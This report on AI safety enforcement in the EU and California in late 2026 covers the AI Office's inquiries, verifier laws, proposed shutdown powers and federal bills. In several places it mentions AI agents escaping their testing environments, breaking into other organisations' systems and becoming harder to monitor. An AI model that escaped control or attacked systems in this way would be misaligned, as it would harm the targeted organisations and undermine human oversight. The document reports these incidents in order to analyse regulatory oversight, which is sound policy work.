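Virkkunen explained the new questions to journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits a system that depends on companies' reports, because a developer cannot report what its monitoring missed.

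The replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on KultureGeek, a small news site. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

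By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no model evaluations under Article 92, no corrective measures under Article 93 and no fines on developers of general-purpose models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Until these are ready, it will find it hard to check developers' results independently, although Article 92 lets it appoint outside experts.

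Any proceedings will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research before release. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this approach some support, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The case would also not depend on the July reporting deadlines, which fell before the Commission could fine anyone, since an inadequate assessment left uncorrected after 2 August would be a continuing failure.

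Critics wanted faster action. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). SaferAI and other organisations had urged the Commission to use its powers early, arguing that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases.

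The Commission has reasons for caution. The Act favours dialogue and requests for information before stronger measures, and a poorly prepared first case could fail in court. Fines also carry political risk. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google 890 million euros in July under a different law. The AI Office could still impose a fine after four months without one, but so far frontier-risk units have received only questions and have no example of an evaluation or sanction to guide their preparation.

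### Signatories, non-signatories and informants

The Commission had warned that non-signatories might face more requests, but the available evidence suggests that cooperation and incidents have mattered as much as signing the Code. The copyright requests went to companies that had stayed out of informal talks. The closest questioning on safety went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole Code, after their agents had broken into other organisations.

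Signatories have better access to the AI Office's thinking through its Signatory Taskforce. After the July meeting on marginal-risk clauses, a signatory could start revising its framework the next day, while a non-signatory such as Meta might learn of the office's new interpretation later, with no chance to discuss it. The Commission has not published the list of companies it questioned in August, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta received more demanding requests than the signatories.

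The AI Office also set up a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security. The Code's drafters had asked for this kind of channel, and it is also open to outside testers, whom SB 53 does not protect. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55.

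The AI Office may therefore already have another account of events when it asks a frontier-risk unit a question. An official who has heard from an engineer that a test ended early can ask for the test's records. The company's answer has to match what its staff know, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine.

### A unit of fewer than forty people

The experts who led the drafting wanted about 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, A3, and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. A3 has far fewer. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gave 37. In October, Uuk cited a New York Times figure of about 40.

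AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. AP was probably counting much the same team, because 38 extra staff would have brought the unit to more than 70 by the autumn. A Commission official told Dagens PS that the whole AI Office has about 145 employees (*EU blir världens AI-polis*).

The unit also had trouble with recruitment and leadership. tportal reports that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while the director of the AI Office ran it temporarily. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but no direct background in AI safety. Dagens PS attributes the slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which compete with AI companies' salaries. The drafters had pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute,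 which hired experts from the leading developers by paying much more and recruiting much faster than is usual in government.

Outside experts make up for some of the staff shortage. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks, but its members don't replace permanent staff who know a company's earlier reports. Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech site AI Founders.

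Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and three officials each spend two working weeks on every Model Report. Reading the reports would take 1,200 working days, about a sixth of what the unit's 36 people can work in a year. The unit could therefore read the reports, but the same people also handle updates, incident reports, formal requests and guidance, and not all of them are technical specialists. Repeating a developer's tests would take far more time than reading about them.

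Long reports have some value even if nobody reads them closely at first. The developer must write down its reasons for release, and the conditions under which they would no longer hold, before anyone knows whether something will go wrong. After an incident, officials can compare the report with what happened, and the company cannot easily invent a better justification. Executives who know this may take the unit's warnings more seriously.

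Reports can give early warning only if officials read them before something goes wrong. If an official notices in March that a low score came from a broken tool, the developer can repeat the test before the model spreads widely. After an attack, the same observation becomes evidence in a penalty case. Long reports can make this worse, because a company can disclose a weak result on page 90 and later claim that the AI Office knew about it. The open letter described by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

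Officials could get more from a small team by choosing one evaluation in each report and asking for a large sample of its transcripts. Developers would not know in advance which evaluation that would be, so they would have to keep all their records in good order. Touzet also suggested that the office concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against basing enforcement priorities on headlines, since that could leave other risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, without scrutiny.

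Having more people read the reports would not solve every problem. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press because the information had not reached it, and in some cases the companies may not have had it either. In such cases, testing models directly and hearing from employees would help more than a longer report.

The AI Office's questions also affect which staff companies assign to answer them. If officials only check that a Model Report has every required heading, a compliance department can write most of it from earlier versions, and the company has little reason to give its testers time for it. If officials ask why a particular run failed, testers have to reply. The August requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring in general terms, so the lawyers coordinating the replies could probably draw on existing documents for much of them. The November question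 about models becoming harder to monitor has to be answered by the people who read the models' reasoning and know what they can no longer see.

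## Autumn 2026: proposals for state-set standards and outside verification

SB 53 does not let California officials order a developer to hand over its test records, as officials in Brussels can. In the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents, the state began planning for outside bodies to check developers' claims. Most of that plan is still advice to the legislature, and the two laws Governor Newsom has signed let developers choose not to take part.

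### Rules for auditors, none for developers

Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognise outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, as competent to assess the risks of an AI system. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how a body can qualify. Applicants will have to show their expertise and submit the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must also set out how it will suspend or remove a verifier, for example over a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

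A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the company controls the verifier. Each year, verifiers must report their methods and any funding changes relevant to their independence.

AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which auditors must register before selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date their reports, avoid ties that could impair their objectivity, and not retaliate against their own whistleblowers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

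SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, a check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would count as a covered audit. A laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of pathogens without giving an opinion on compliance might not have to register. Many of the outside testers that frontier-risk units already hire could therefore continue their work without registering.

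Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. SB 813 explicitly rules out any such duty, and a press release from Sen. McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. The act's one modest benefit to developers is that, if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

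Under the first drafts, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which would have given companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. A later draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, provided for a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped the presumption and the commission. Under the final act, working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies help identify standards, but developers don't have to meet them.

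The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature", according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The Chamber's witness argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register could lend credibility to poor work. This is a fair criticism of a register alone, which tells customers who an auditor is but not how competent they are. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to publish competence criteria a year before registration becomes compulsory, but those criteria will apply only to auditors who want the state's designation.

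### The November recommendations

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. He asked how to require AI companies to have outside evaluators, verified SB 53 frameworks and a shutdown mechanism, and to report incidents in which they lose control of a model. He had rejected some of these ideas when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He also told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

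The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI regulation. The table compares its main recommendations with current law.

| Subject | California law in early December 2026 | Recommendation |
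|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside verification | Voluntary | Licensed verifiers test and assess throughout training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | 15 days, in most cases only after death, injury or catastrophe | 48 hours for most reports; any loss of control counts, even if nobody is hurt |
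| Emergency shutdown | No state power to order one | Developers must show that they can shut models down; the state can order it |
| AI that does AI research | Covered only as part of internal use | Quarterly reports on computing power; the state may impose a cap |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors have no protection under SB 53 | Protection for contractors and former employees |

Public accounts don't make clear exactly who would have to meet the standards. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "all AI companies". Rob Wiblin describes minimum standards for large frontier developers in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of his podcast. Wiblin's version is more plausible, since a small firm that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model could hardly comply with rules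 about training.

The shutdown power would be for emergencies in which the developer has not acted. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to issue an order. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate.

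The limits on the power matter because a shutdown affects everyone who uses a model. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). An order restricting one dangerous function would do much less damage, but officials would need to understand the model well enough to know which function to restrict, and they would probably have to ask the frontier-risk unit.

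The recommendation on research concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The report does not recommend an immediate cap. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign for a special legislative session, calls for one in *Newsom*, arguing that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

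None of these proposals is law. Legislators could not file new bills until 7 December, and Newsom, who floated a special session in September, had not called one by early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised quick action on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research when he welcomed the report.

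The procedure the legislature chooses will affect how soon developers have to comply. By default, a law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgency measure, though Wiblin expects the strictest rules to be harder to pass that way. He also expects developers to challenge a law in court, arguing that it violates free speech or due process, or that it regulates activity outside California.

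Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta is testing what existing law can do. In the week of the report, he sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

### If the company could not move the threshold

SB 53 lets a company set its own threshold and change it if it publishes a justification. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum standards, and according to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they met them. If a company could not, a court could bar further development until it proved compliance.

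In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people using the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, under the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for itself. If the state had set the same limit and left the burden of proof with the company, that result might well not have been enough to show that the model was under it. The averages had a margin of 13 points, so people using the model might really have averaged 76% rather than 63%, which would make the multiple 3.04.

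The frontier-risk unit would then have to run a better trial, or the company would have to apply the safeguards. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving the margin takes about four times as many people, or 32 to 40 in each group instead of eight to ten. With the same averages, the upper figure would be 2.78, just inside the limit, though this ignores the uncertainty about the control group.

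Under state-set thresholds, testers would spend more time measuring and less time deciding where the limit should be. They would have less influence over policy, but they could cite a fixed standard when an executive wants to release a model. Lawyers would still have plenty of work, because a dispute over a few percentage points could stop a launch.

A common minimum would also weaken the incentive SB 53 gives companies to write vague promises, because no company could avoid a required test by leaving it out of its framework. A binding standard for every large developer would address the difficulty of acting alone, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause.

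The main weakness of fixed thresholds is that they become outdated, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. A state agency would face the same problem with less information, and SB 813 gives the agency until 2028 just to write the rules for verifiers. The agency could save time by adopting standards drafted by others. According to Wiblin, the November report approvingly cites the work of one such group, Guidelight AI Standards.

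The agency would also depend on people who know the models, many of whom work in frontier-risk units. SB 813 already reserves places for company engineers in its working groups. A unit that now drafts its own company's threshold might advise the state on thresholds for all developers, which would spread its expertise but also let developers influence the rules that bind them.

### Evidence first, or rules first

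The Carnegie Endowment's "Trust but Verify" report, published eight days before the governor's recommendations, is more cautious. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which rules that come too early may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because legislators can use the evidence that companies disclose to write better laws. But they consider the act insufficient and say California also needs more capable evaluators, enough information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

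Gathering evidence first is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards work. But that approach depends on the law producing the evidence, and in Cal OES's view SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the most informative incident of the year. Even someone who would rather wait before letting the state set thresholds has good reason to support changing the reporting rules immediately.

In October the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three states let developers write their own thresholds, so California would depart from a model that two other states have copied if it adopted the November recommendations.

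Developers have welcomed parts of the programme. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, said the governor's report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, and stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release. A company can sincerely want such rules while preferring one national version to several state ones.

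### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan's office, would create that national version. It combines much of SB 53 with licensed verifiers and emergency orders, and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would run it. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes three tiers of developers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

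| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above 50 million dollars and at least 1 billion spent on AI development | A framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above 5 billion dollars and at least 10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

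The spending test would catch a well-funded company that has few customers, which California's test of 500 million dollars in yearly revenue can miss.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers any loss of control and any unauthorised access to model weights, even if nobody is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also wider than California's, because it includes help with developing or releasing a cyber weapon even if a person then directs the attack. The federal law would therefore clearly cover frontier-risk units' tests of how much a model helps human hackers.

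Verifiers would assess whether a company's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, which the bill defines as outweighed by the model's expected benefits. This test is vague because a verifier would have to weigh things that no benchmark measures, such as the value of faster medical research against a small chance of a mass attack. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days, renewable, on a full one.

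Ordinary violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that skipped a required test and kept the model on sale for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. SB 53, by contrast, does not specify how to count violations.

In exchange, the bill would bar states from adding obligations on transparency, auditing, verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's framework as a floor, but the bill would make the federal rules a ceiling on those subjects. The list does not include shutdown orders or caps on AI research, so California might argue that it could still adopt them. Tam's overview from late November, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, notes that Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals for audits and shutdown powers.

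### Voluntary promises and a spending rule

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement on deadlines, issued after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would hire an auditor and publish a timetable for controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. They agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

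The last promise closely addresses what went wrong in July, and a unit could cite it when asking for engineers and monitoring tools. But the companies choose the auditor, and nobody can fine them for missing a date. State law might give the accord some indirect force. If a developer falsely claimed in public to have the promised controls, California's attorney general could invoke SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

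In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by having outside evaluators work inside every frontier company. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, according to CalMatters. The closest precedent is the six-day inquiry at OpenAI's offices in August. Permanent evaluators could follow a model from its first training run and see alerts as they arrived. They might have questioned the decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July. Their value depends on terms that a pledge does not settle, such as whether they may publish without permission and what happens if the company asks them to leave.

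State senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would instead require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the figures and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Developers don't publish what their frontier-risk units cost, so the bill could produce the first comparable numbers. However, the money might not go to those units. Unless the bill defines safety research tightly, a developer could count work that makes its products more reliable, or relabel research it was already doing.

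### What outside verifiers would do to the unit

An outside verifier might give a frontier-risk unit more influence inside the company, repeat its work, or end up serving the company's interests. There is already some evidence about the last risk. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using credits that OpenAI paid for. The headline puts the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. METR and its partner still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI had limited what they could examine.

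A developer can therefore influence a verifier by choosing which questions to allow, even if it doesn't interfere with the answers. SB 813's rule against fees that depend on results would not prevent this. The November report recommends full access, which would do more to prevent it.

The need for repeat business is another source of pressure on verifiers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that a verifier would not lose its next contract over a critical finding. This is the most direct remedy proposed, but an unfamiliar verifier would take longer to understand a company's systems, and the unit's testers would have to explain them.

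Verifiers may also hope for jobs at the companies they check. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the enacted law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. The pool of experts is small, and a long ban on such moves could leave few of them willing to become auditors. Cuéllar co-led Newsom's 2025 study, helped to write the Carnegie report and then joined Anthropic, while another of the report's writers now works at Cal OES. They did that work before they moved, and nothing suggests that it was biased.

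How much work is duplicated depends on what the outside reviewers do. In 2028 a developer that has signed both the Code and the accord could have outside evaluators testing its model for the EU, an auditor checking its procedures for Illinois, the accord's auditor and its own embedded evaluators. All of them would want records from the same testers. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar rules, which would save some paperwork. Repeating a test is less wasteful than repeating paperwork, because a second team may catch a faulty result.

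The strongest argument for verifiers is that executives could no longer quietly overrule the unit. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and outsiders may never learn of it. If a verifier saw the group's recommendation and had to send its findings to the state unredacted, officials would know when the company had gone ahead against advice. But this could also make staff more careful about what they write, as SB 53 already does, and a company might treat the verifier's approval as a reason to cut its own testing.

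For now there are too few verifiers to have much effect, good or bad. Wiblin, who supports the California plan, concedes that there are not enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. Many of the people a new verification organisation needs, such as those who have run a bioweapons trial or read thousands of agents' transcripts, work for developers, so outside verification may at first grow partly by hiring staff from the units it is supposed to check.
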